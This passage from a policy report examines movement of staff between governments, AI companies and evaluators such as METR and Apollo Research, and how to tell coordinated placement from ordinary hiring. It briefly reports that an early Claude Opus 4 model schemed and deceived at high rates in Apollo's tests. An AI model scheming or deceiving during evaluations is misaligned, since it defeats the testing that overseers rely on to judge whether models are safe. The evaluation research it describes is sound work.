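| Meta | 9 | No count |

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had 36 former Biden officials between them and at least five former Trump officials, a ratio of about seven to one. This could reflect how many people from each administration were looking for work rather than a strong political preference. Nearly all of Biden's roughly 4,000 appointees had to leave by January 2025, and 36 is 0.9 percent of them. Trump's administration was still in office, and if about 560 of its appointees had left by October 2026, five hires would be the same share.

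The number who had left is unknown, and the two counts used different methods. The Revolving Door Project searched systematically for Biden officials, while 财联社 gave minimum figures for recent appointments. Liddell had left government years earlier and sits on a board, so he differs from an official who takes a full-time job. The comparison is too rough to show whether either company prefers Democrats.

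It is better evidence that the companies want people who understand whichever government is in power. Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told 财联社 that the companies know the administration can affect their business in many ways, including through government purchasing and export controls. She thought Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon had taught them the value of good relations with the White House. She also suggested that officials may be attracted by the prospect of share sales, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that some may expect to have more say over AI inside a company than in government.

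Good connections gave Anthropic little protection. Liddell joined its board in February, and by the end of that month Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. These defeats count against the claim that Anthropic gained influence by appointing Liddell, though it might have fared even worse without him.

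Sacks and the Revolving Door Project draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar moves. Sacks sees the former officials as a link between Anthropic and an administration that wanted to control AI. The Revolving Door Project thinks companies hire such people to get weak regulation and profitable contracts. To choose between these accounts, a reader would need to know what the officials did after they joined the companies, such as whom they contacted and which bills they tried to change.

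### Rules on jobs after public office

American law mostly limits what former officials may do for a new employer, not which employer they may join. An official who leaves CAISI on a Friday can usually start at an AI company on Monday. The main rules are criminal laws that apply across the executive branch:

| When | What the law restricts | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| During job talks | Officials may not work on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating | Until the talks end without a job, unless the official gets a waiver |
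| After leaving | Former officials may not contact the government for somebody else about a specific contract, case or similar matter on which they worked substantially | Permanently |
| After leaving | The same ban covers specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
| After leaving a senior post | Former officials may not contact their old department to seek official action for somebody else | One year, or two for the most senior |

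Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must notify their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate for a private-sector job. Under a similar rule, Clifford would have had to tell the British government when his talks with Anthropic began.

The restrictions leave a large gap because they concern contact with the government. A former official can usually advise colleagues behind the scenes on how an agency's officials think and whom to approach, and that advice may be what the company is paying for. The permanent ban applies to matters with identifiable parties, not to general policy, so someone who helped write testing guidelines for the whole industry could join a company and work on its response to them.

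A federal ethics rule generally bars officials from taking part in specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises it. President Biden required his appointees to sign a pledge that extended this to two years, but President Trump revoked the order behind the pledge in January 2025. The one-year rule would still have applied to Burns's dealings with Anthropic, since he had worked there recently.

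Britain relies more on case-by-case conditions. Until October 2025, former ministers and the most senior officials applied to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking an outside job. Its treatment of Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, shows how such a review works. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) considered three risks in his plan to become a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic:

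- **Reward for past decisions.** Sunak had made AI a priority and set up the AI Safety Institute, but the Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to Anthropic. He had met the company at a round table in May 2023 and never one to one. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.
- **Inside information.** He had left office 14 months earlier, and both the government and the technology had changed since. The committee thought the risk was lower for that reason, though it could not be sure that everything he knew was out of date.
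- **Unfair access.** The committee thought that any approach by Sunak to the British government on Anthropic's behalf would look like lobbying, whatever its purpose.

It therefore advised that for two years after leaving office Sunak should not lobby or initiate contact with the government for Anthropic, or advise the company on government contracts. His work should stay within broad strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. The two years ran from July 2024, so these limits expired in July 2026, less than a year after the advice. The ban on using privileged information has no end date.

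ACOBA could publish its advice but could not punish anyone who ignored it. *Letter from Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster on Propriety and ethics* (McFadden, 2025) set out the government's plan to close the committee and enforce the rules more strongly. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards has taken over applications from former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission has taken over those from the most senior officials. Less senior civil servants, who would include most researchers at the AI Security Institute, apply to their own department.

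The government also created an Ethics and Integrity Commission on October 13, 2025, and added financial penalties to the rules on outside jobs, according to a 2026 letter on ethics and standards from Baroness Anderson, a government minister. The commission promotes standards across public life but does not decide individual applications. A former minister who seriously breaks the rules may now have to repay severance money. This gives the rules some force, although the sum is small compared with what an AI company can pay.

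None of these changes would have dealt with Clifford's case, because he was taking a company job while keeping a public one. Officials assessed him under a separate code for board members of public bodies, which left the decision to the department responsible for ARIA. Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on movement between senior policy roles and large technology companies. An independent body that had to approve holding both kinds of job and publish its reasons before the company job began would have answered most of the MPs' questions in advance.

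### METR, Apollo Research and the companies they test

These rules do not cover private evaluators, although governments and the public increasingly rely on their findings. Staff at METR and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive people, may have ties to the companies whose models they test. The organisations themselves also need those companies' cooperation, which is a separate problem.

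Former company staff bring useful knowledge. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR shortly before METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Somebody with his background would know where to look for problems and which of the company's explanations to doubt. But a recruit from Anthropic who worked on such an assessment while still owning shares in the company would have an actual conflict of interest, because a damaging report could reduce the shares' value. A recruit who had sold every share might still raise a perceived conflict.

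Someone who left a company in protest may judge it too harshly rather than too leniently. A strong opinion is not a private interest in the usual sense, and an evaluation organisation that excluded everyone with strong opinions about AI risk would have few eligible applicants. Having a colleague from a different background check their judgement would be more proportionate than excluding them.

METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier companies' staff, which protects its budget from them. Rules for individuals need to cover shares, recent employers and discussions about future jobs. The simplest rule would require each published assessment to state how many contributors had worked for the company being assessed in the past two years, whether any held its shares, and whether any had discussed a job there during the work. An evaluator can disclose this without naming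 anyone.

For METR, recusing researchers during job talks is more practical than imposing a cooling-off period. California courts do not enforce non-compete clauses, so METR probably couldn't make a departing researcher wait six months before starting at Anthropic. It could ask the companies not to recruit its staff during an assessment, but American competition law treats many agreements not to hire as illegal, so any such agreement would need careful limits. Apollo, in London, has more freedom to use paid notice periods.

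No staff policy can remove an evaluator's dependence on access. A company that dislikes a report can offer less time or information for the next one. There is some evidence from Apollo's record that evaluators can resist this pressure. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in tests, and Anthropic published that advice in May 2025. One case can't show how often evaluators hold back, especially since the public knows about this one only because Anthropic chose to publish the advice.

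Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on training models to scheme less. This carries a risk familiar from financial auditing, where a firm that helps design a client's system may be reluctant to find fault with it later. Close cooperation may still be the only way to study the newest models. An evaluator can reduce the risk by giving later tests to people who did not work on the training method.

Readers still have to take a lot on trust, as METR's October assessment shows. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic broadly agreed. This finding is a poor test of METR's independence because news that alarms safety researchers may please investors, and Anthropic's shares began trading the following month.

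Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that the risks of publishing the report did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and he asked for it by December 11.

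His proposal would let somebody other than the company and its chosen evaluator see the evidence, but it would still depend on Anthropic's consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. With a legal right of access, an evaluator would no longer need to keep a company's goodwill to test its next model, though the evaluator's staff could still hope to work for the company.

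## What evidence distinguishes coordination from ordinary hiring

Coordination requires at least two parties who agree on who will work where and for what purpose, whereas one person can have a conflict of interest alone. The agreement can be open or secret, spoken or written, and can cover keeping people in their jobs as well as moving them.

Anyone who alleges coordination should be able to name the parties, the posts and the purpose, and to show that the parties accepted some obligation. For example, if a funder hoped an agency would appoint a certain person and the agency appoints somebody else, the funder has grounds to complain only if the agency had agreed to appoint the funder's choice.

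Several ordinary situations can look like coordination. People who share a belief may apply to the same employers without discussing it. Two organisations with the same funder may exchange staff because they do similar work, and this is coordination only if somebody agreed who would move. Directors of two nonprofits may recommend each other's former staff because they know and trust those people, but if the directors promise to take each other's candidates, they are coordinating.

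One person's public act can also prompt another's without any agreement between them. Joe Benton published his reasons for leaving Anthropic partly because of another researcher's resignation in September 2026, but that alone doesn't show that the two coordinated.

An openly advertised placement programme does meet the definition of coordination, because the programme, the host office and the participant agree on a placement. They usually do so for a published purpose, such as giving government more technical expertise. The Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in American government offices, is one example. Critics of such a programme usually suspect a further, unpublished purpose, such as getting a particular law passed. They need separate evidence for that purpose, because the programme's existence doesn't prove it.

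### Ten graduates at one agency

Suppose ten graduates of one AI policy course, all worried about the same risks, take jobs at the same government agency within a year.

They may each have seen the agency's advertisements and applied without consulting the others. In that case, nobody coordinated their choices, which were similar because their views and training were similar.

Now suppose their mentor told the class that government needs people who understand AI, and that this agency is a good place to start. The mentor influenced the graduates if some of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere. But they still didn't coordinate, because nobody agreed who would take which post, and a graduate who ignored the advice would not have broken a promise.

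Finally, suppose the mentor listed the ten posts with the most control over the agency's AI rules and assigned one to each graduate, and the graduates all agreed to apply in order to push for stricter rules. The mentor and the graduates coordinated, but the agency was part of that coordination only if somebody there knew of the plan and agreed to help.

The employment records would be identical in all three cases. Applications might be better evidence, because graduates working from the mentor's list would avoid competing with each other. If each graduate had instead picked one of the ten posts at random, the chance that no two picked the same one would be about 1 in 2,800. But graduates might also apply for different posts because they are friends who agreed not to compete, or because their specialisms suit different posts.

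A mentor who circulates a list of vacancies is doing what any careers office does. The list is evidence of coordination if it matches named people to posts, and stronger evidence if it also includes instructions for what they should do once hired.

### The K Street Project

After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, some of their leaders tried to get lobbying firms and trade associations to hire Republicans. The effort became known as the K Street Project, after the Washington street associated with lobbyists. Some of its activities fit the definition of coordination better than others.

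In a 2003 Washington Monthly article, Nicholas Confessore described how Tom DeLay, a House Republican leader, compiled a list in 1995 of the 400 largest political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign donations. The list showed what share of each committee's money went to each party. DeLay invited lobbyists to his office and showed them whether he had listed them as "friendly" or "unfriendly". The list is good evidence of pressure over donations but provides little evidence about hiring.

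The evidence about hiring comes from private meetings that Senator Rick Santorum began holding in 2001 with about two dozen Republican lobbyists. Every Tuesday they passed round a list of vacant lobbying jobs and discussed whom to support. Once Santorum had settled on a candidate, the lobbyists made the Republican leaders' preference known. Rod Chandler, a former congressman who had taken part, identified the people involved, the jobs and the purpose when he said on the record that everyone there understood the aim was to place Republicans in key positions.

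Employers who ignored such preferences could face threats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Ethics Committee Chides DeLay on Conduct*, the committee privately rebuked DeLay for threatening a trade association that had hired a prominent Democrat as its president. The association had not agreed to any plan.

Fox News' *Senate GOP to End Partisan Job Posting Practice* reported in 2006 that Grover Norquist, the activist who founded the K Street Project, said it was only a website listing vacancies and tracking hires, separate from the Senate job lists. It also reported Santorum's denial that he was the Senate's liaison to the project. Even if both men were right about what "K Street Project" referred to, the Tuesday meetings would still be coordination. The website alone would not be, because anyone can publish a list of who has hired whom.

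Some of the evidence was never hidden. Norquist's site displayed Republicans' names in red and Democrats' in blue, according to Fox News' *Sides Try to Position K Street Lobbyists Scandal for Political Advantage*. Chandler spoke about the Tuesday meetings within about two years of their start. But a 1996 meeting at which Republican leaders told company chiefs to remove Democrats from their Washington offices went unreported for seven years, until Confessore wrote about it. The House later banned its members from influencing private employers' hiring on party grounds, according to the House Ethics Committee.

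Counting moves would not have revealed the plan. The Center for Public Integrity's *Candidates for GOP House Leader also have ties to K Street* (2006) found that at least 19 former staff of the three men competing to succeed DeLay had become lobbyists. Confessore credited DeLay with placing about a dozen of his own aides in such jobs. The numbers are similar, but all 19 could have found their jobs through ordinary hiring.

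### Agreements not to recruit

Some technology companies coordinated to keep their staff. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2010) describes five agreements among Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar. Each agreement was between two companies and banned cold calls, in which a recruiter approaches another firm's employee who has not applied for a job. Senior executives made the agreements directly with each other and did not tell the affected employees.

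People could still apply for jobs at the other company, so some would have moved anyway. Anyone counting moves would probably have missed the agreements, or taken a low number as a sign of loyal staff.

The proof was in emails, many of which Koh (2014) set out as the judge in *In re High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation*, a lawsuit by the companies' workers. In May 2005 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, complained to Bruce Chizen, Adobe's chief executive, that Adobe was recruiting Apple's staff. Chizen suggested a mutual ban on recruiting senior staff only. Jobs replied that Apple would then feel free to approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen immediately offered a ban covering all employees. The next day, Adobe's head of human resources told recruiters about the agreement.

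Other emails showed the companies enforcing their agreements. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple employee in 2007, Jobs complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt. Google fired the recruiter within the hour, and Schmidt wrote to Jobs to apologise. It would be hard to explain why Google fired a recruiter for trying to recruit if the companies had no agreement.

The companies also had directors in common. Bill Campbell chaired Intuit's board, was co-lead director of Apple and advised Google. These positions alone would have shown only that the companies could communicate easily. They mattered because the emails showed Campbell carrying messages about recruitment between Jobs and Google.

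The first of the five agreements began by May 2005, more than five years before the Justice Department filed its public complaint in September 2010. Boulton (2010), in *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*, reported that the department had been investigating for about a year by then. Koh's order came four years after the complaint. Investigators and the workers' lawyers could demand internal documents, which journalists and watchdogs usually can't.

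Fortune's *Judge rejects $324 million settlement over hiring at Apple, Google, others* (2014) noted that the companies denied conspiring to hold down wages. Courthouse News reported Apple's argument that it had made three separate agreements and had not joined one overall conspiracy. The companies settled, so no jury decided whether the agreements formed one plan. Similarly, proof that a funder had arranged one post with one agency would not establish that the funder was placing people across the government.

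### Parallel conduct in antitrust law

American courts have long had to distinguish agreements from behaviour that looks similar. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, but a company can usually set its own prices as high as it likes. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same day, they may have agreed to, or one may have copied the other.

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (Souter, 2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to resist new competitors and stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court held that parallel conduct and a bare allegation of conspiracy were not enough for the case to proceed. The customers had to allege facts that suggested an earlier agreement, because each company could have had its own reasons to act as it did.

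A plaintiff needs stronger evidence to get to trial. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers alleged that Japanese rivals had agreed to sell at a loss to drive them out of business. The Supreme Court said that evidence of a conspiracy must tend to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) lists the additional facts, or "plus factors", that courts look for. The table adds a hypothetical hiring counterpart for each.

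| Plus factor | Possible counterpart in hiring |
|---|---|
| Acts that would harm a company unless others joined in | An agency passes over clearly better applicants for a funder's candidates |
| Behaviour that makes sense only under an agreement | An agency holds a post open for a named person who has not applied |
| Regular opportunities to communicate | The funder and the hiring manager meet every month |
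| Results that suggest successful coordination | The funder's candidates win nearly every post they apply for |
| No believable legitimate reason, or an invented one | The agency gives a false reason for not advertising a post |

Outside court, the most useful question is whether independent choices would explain the evidence as well as coordination would. If they would, more examples of the same behaviour may not help to distinguish the two.

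The legal threshold for evidence is harder to apply to hiring. Courts are strict partly because a company that loses can owe three times the damages and its executives may go to prison. Kovacic and colleagues suggest that less evidence could be enough where a mistaken finding would do less harm. For example, a journalist needs much less evidence to ask a funder about a grant than to accuse the funder of placing agents in government.

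Plus factors also assume that the parties are rivals. Competing manufacturers have little reason to share confidential sales figures, so sharing them is suspicious. A funder and its grantees are supposed to talk to each other, and an agency may need advice from outside experts, so regular contact in these cases is much weaker evidence of coordination.

Some critics think courts are too demanding even in price-fixing cases. *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) argues that judges in dozens of cases dismissed plus factors one at a time, although together they made a strong case. Defenders of an AI organisation can make the same mistake by finding an innocent explanation for each fact without asking whether those explanations are believable together.

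### Former employees in election law

American election law uses "coordination" in a different sense. Donation limits would be easy to avoid if a candidate could tell a wealthy supporter which advertisements to buy. An advertisement that an outside group coordinates with a campaign therefore counts as a contribution to that campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) looks at who paid, what the advertisement said, and how the payer and the campaign interacted.

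The FEC's *Coordinated communications* explains that a job move can satisfy the last part of the test, but only if:

1. the person worked for the candidate's campaign or a party committee within 120 days before the group bought or distributed the advertisement;
2. the person used information about the campaign's plans or needs, or passed it to the group that paid;
3. the information was material to the advertisement.

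Under Federal Election Commission (FEC) rules, a job move alone is not enough to show coordination. Information from public sources doesn't count, and a group can protect itself with a written firewall policy that stops the relevant staff from sharing information. The FEC shortened the period it looks back over from the whole election cycle to 120 days, so the length is a policy choice, not a measure of how long inside knowledge stays useful.

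One way to distinguish coordination from ordinary hiring is to ask what information a person took to a new job and what the employer did with it. Suppose a researcher leaves an evaluation organisation to join an AI company and reveals which tests the organisation plans to run next. That could compromise the tests, but hiring the researcher for general skill at testing models would be ordinary.

The FEC says that a communication can be coordinated without any agreement or formal collaboration. A former employee could pass on a campaign's plans without the candidate's knowledge. Meeting the election-law test would therefore not prove a common plan about who takes which job. Anyone who calls hiring "coordinated" should say which meaning they intend.

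### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change our minds. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the odds.

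Kovacic and colleagues illustrate this with price-fixing, starting from odds of 1 to 3 that a cartel exists. If 15 percent of cartels but only 0.1 percent of competing firms tell their sales staff to put price before volume, that instruction has a likelihood ratio of 150. Finding it raises the odds to 50 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent. Stable market shares are more common among cartels than this instruction, at 67 percent, but they also occur in 20 percent of competitive markets. Their likelihood ratio is only about 3.3, which raises the probability from 25 to 53 percent.

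Suppose the probability of a secret placement plan is initially 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. A critic then discovers that the two organisations have the same funder. In a small field with few funders, the probability of a shared funder might be 90 percent if there is a plan and 80 percent if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, so the probability of a plan rises from 5 percent to 5.6 percent.

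Now suppose the critic finds a document assigning named people to government posts. The chance of finding one might be only 20 percent if there is a plan, but if it is 0.02 percent without a plan, the likelihood ratio is 1,000. The odds of a plan then become about 53 to 1, or a probability of 98 percent.

All these hiring figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the chance of a plan had been 1 in 1,000 before the document appeared, it would now be about 50 percent. A critic and a defender who start with very different odds may still disagree after seeing the document, but both should think a plan much more likely than before.

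### Why ten weak signs may count as one

Critics often present a long list of connections. Suppose ten researchers went to the same conferences, have friends in common, read the same forum, and so on, for a total of ten signs, each 1.5 times as probable if there is a plan as if there isn't. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.5^10, or about 58, which would raise the probability of a plan from 5 percent to 75 percent.

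Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent of each other both when there is a plan and when there isn't. These signs are not independent, because people in the same small community tend to have all of them. If the first sign shows that the researchers belong to that community and the other nine follow from their membership, the combined ratio is still 1.5, and the probability of a plan rises only to about 7 percent.

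The correct calculation takes each sign in the light of those before it:

combined ratio = ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 given sign 1 × ratio for sign 3 given signs 1 and 2, and so on.

Facts can be stronger evidence together than separately. An agency may rewrite a job description for ordinary reasons, and a nonprofit may encourage a graduate to prepare for government work. But if the nonprofit sent the graduate the new wording before the agency published it, somebody had probably shared it privately. That would not prove a plan, but it would give investigators a specific question to ask.

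### Kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest

The ranking below is approximate, because a vague statement from a participant may be weaker evidence than a detailed record of an agency passing over better candidates.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs or training | People with the same concerns choose the same field | Instructions about which jobs to take |
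| A shared funder | The field has few funders | A grant condition about a particular post |
| Shared directors or regular meetings | Experienced people sit on several boards | Messages in which they discuss appointments |
| More moves than chance would produce | Friends and teams move together, or the employer is popular | The same excess in a later period |
| Repeated recommendations from one person | Employers trust that person's judgement | A promise to accept the candidates |
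| An employer acting against its apparent interest | The chosen candidate had strengths that outsiders couldn't see | A false explanation from the employer |
| A private list matching people to posts | A careers adviser was noting who might suit which job | Proof that people acted on the list |
| Complaints or punishment when somebody departs from a plan | A manager was angry about losing staff | A reference to an earlier promise |
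| Testimony from a participant | The witness has a grudge or remembers badly | A second participant who agrees independently |
| Messages or a contract in which the parties agree on placements | The document is a forgery or a proposal that nobody accepted | Later messages carrying out the agreement |

The evidence in both the K Street and no-recruitment cases falls near the bottom of this table. Chandler described meetings he had attended, and messages from the technology companies showed their executives making and enforcing agreements. Shared politics or shared directors could not have proved coordination in either case.

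### Secret plans and missing documents

A rule that accepted only documents as evidence of coordination would miss careful conspirators, because people who plan something in secret tend to avoid writing it down. *The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) notes that plaintiffs in price-fixing cases can rarely produce a "smoking gun" because the crime is secret by nature.

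A plan that involves many people needs instructions and corrections, and some of these are likely to be in writing. When a colleague asked about sharing Google's "Do Not Call" list with competitors, Schmidt replied by email that he would prefer it done verbally because "I don't want to create a paper trail", and the email later became evidence. Pixar's executives told staff to keep records in case Apple accused the company of breaking their agreement.

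People who refuse to join a plan may also expose it. When Steve Jobs asked Palm, another technology company, for a similar agreement, its chief executive, Edward Colligan, replied in writing that the proposal was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal". A funder trying to place people in many offices would risk a written refusal like this from anyone it approached.

These examples can't show how often secret plans succeed, because we know only about the ones that left evidence. But this uncertainty applies to every organisation, so it gives no reason to suspect one more than another.

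How much missing documents matter depends on how hard people have looked for them. Suppose again that the odds of a plan are 1 to 19. If an ordinary search would find documents from 20 percent of real plans, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, and the probability of a plan falls only from 5 to 4 percent. If a court orders the organisations to hand over their messages, a search might find documents from 90 percent of real plans. Finding nothing then has a ratio of about 0.1, and the probability falls from 5 to about 0.5 percent. The lack of documents doesn't make a plan more likely in either case.

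A critic without a court order can still ask for records that would help test the suspicion, such as grant conditions, job applications and emails between a funder and a hiring office. The funder can publish its grant agreements, and the agency can say whether it advertised the post and who made the hiring decision. If they refuse, the critic can report the refusal and the unanswered questions, but should still describe the plan as only suspected.

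## Government fellows and advisers linked to an AI safety funder

The best-documented case of suspected placement in AI policy concerns Open Philanthropy, the safety funder now called Coefficient Giving. From 2019 it funded a research centre at Georgetown University whose staff went on to work in the Biden White House. In 2021 it started a fellowship that places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics suspect that the funder used these posts to steer policy in Anthropic's favour.

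### How the Horizon fellowship works

The funder, Open Philanthropy, ran the fellowship itself at first. In 2021 it invited applications from people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. It selected the first fellows with help from outside advisers, and fellows needed its agreement to stay for a second term. Open Philanthropy put the cost of this first group at $2,869,940 and published the fellows' names and host organisations.

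Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the project, then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He had helped to launch the Georgetown centre and had worked briefly for OpenAI as a contractor. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) sets out how the scheme works for people starting in 2027:

1. Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a paid work test.
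2. It trains them part-time for about three months.
3. Fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. The hosts decide whether to make an offer, and most fellows get several.
4. Horizon pays the salary, while the host directs and supervises the work.

Horizon has more than 100 fellows and alumni. Pay starts at $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, and rises to at least $190,000 for senior fellows.

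A donor who wanted a particular person in a particular office would therefore need the fellow to apply there and the office to agree. But hosts can choose only from the people Horizon has selected. If Horizon favoured applicants who worried about catastrophic risks, its hosts would tend to get fellows who worried about them, even if nobody steered individual placements.

Horizon denies selecting people for their opinions. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions and that fellows and hosts set their own agenda. He described the relationship with Open Philanthropy as hands-off from the beginning. Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. These assurances are easier to accept for the later fellows than for the first group,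 because the 2021 call asked for an interest in subjects that the funder named among its top priorities. This probably attracted people who shared the funder's concerns, although it did not test their political opinions.

### Borrowed staff in federal agencies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and some nonprofits. Under guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the lending organisation must have employed the person for at least 90 days in a career position. An assignment can last two years and may be extended for two more. The agency and the lender negotiate how to split the cost, so the government may pay all, some or none of it.

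Federal conflict-of-interest law bars staff on loan to the government from taking part in a matter in which they, or the organisation they are connected with, have a financial interest. The guidance doesn't mention donors to the organisation that lends them. A Georgetown professor on loan could not decide on a grant to Georgetown, but these terms don't clearly bar the professor from working on a policy that might affect a Georgetown donor's investments.

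Under the guidance, agencies also should not offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the Act to help people change careers. This is in some tension with Horizon's aim of launching careers in public service, although many fellows never join an agency under the Act.

GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined four agencies that auditors expected to use the Act often, and found that all four used it infrequently. The Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration reported a total of 519 incoming assignments over the five fiscal years to 2020. At each agency, borrowed staff made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce. The agencies usually found people through existing professional relationships and seldom advertised. The government-wide total is unknown because the personnel office lacks complete data, and the office rejected the auditors' advice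 to collect it.

### Fellows in Congress

The regulation in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* does not list the offices of members of Congress in its definition of a federal agency, although press accounts often describe congressional fellows as working under the Act. Those offices have their own ethics rules, which are stricter about who pays fellows.

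House offices should not give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit their sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, keeps paying her while she works for the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her help if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

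The Senate looks at where a fellow's pay originally comes from. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, fellows whose pay comes primarily from one individual, company or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. The Project On Government Oversight argues in *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that neither the Senate nor the House applies its rules properly.

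### Politico's report of October 2023

Brendan Bordelon brought the fellowship to wide attention in a Politico article of October 13, 2023. According to Lazzaro's summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

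AI specialists have good reason to prefer the senators who lead on AI, so this concentration is less remarkable than it would be if fellows chose offices at random. If five fellows each joined a different one of the 100 Senate offices at random, the chance that all three of Schumer's lieutenants would get one would be about 1 in 16,000. Fellows can also usually choose between offices. When Open Philanthropy designed the scheme, it noted that 100 congressional offices had wanted one of 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2019, and that fellows of TechCongress, a scheme for technologists, had received seven offers each in 2020.

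The call for applications was public, and so was a list of the first fellows and hosts, which is hard to reconcile with Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert. A better criticism is that few people who dealt with a Senate office would have known who paid its AI adviser.

The critics in Bordelon's reporting also feared that the network's fellows would draw Congress towards speculative long-term dangers and away from present harms, and that licences would protect the leading companies from competition. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and spare smaller developers of less dangerous systems. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, thought such rules would give today's leading companies an advantage.

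### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies about borrowed staff. He noted that the government had taken more than 100 actions under President Biden's executive order on AI but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. In his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he suggested that outside organisations might have supplied the extra workers needed, and concluded that large technology companies were influencing AI policy "from the inside".

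Cruz's letter doesn't establish that. It mentions other possible explanations for the speed of the work, including that agencies had paused other projects or given existing staff more to do. It relies on articles in Politico and the New York Post for who was paying borrowed staff. It also treats Moskovitz, a philanthropist with shares in one AI company, as if he were a large AI company.

But his questions were good. He asked for the name, office and duties of each borrowed worker, and the written agreement for the assignment. Agencies have to keep these agreements, so Commerce could have answered. Axios reported that the agencies had until July 15 to reply, and that a longer investigation could follow if Republicans won the Senate, which they did that November.

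Cruz widened the inquiry with two more letters, which contain allegations and requests for information rather than findings. In September he asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, to explain RAND's role in drafting the executive order and to identify staff who had worked with the government, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). Later that year he asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the law by trying to influence American AI policy without registering. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) named a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

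Cruz himself has complained that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, quotes him in support of the fellowship and adds that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government. Someone could accept that government is short of AI expertise and still object to one donor funding so much of the effort to supply it.

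### Horizon fellows and export controls

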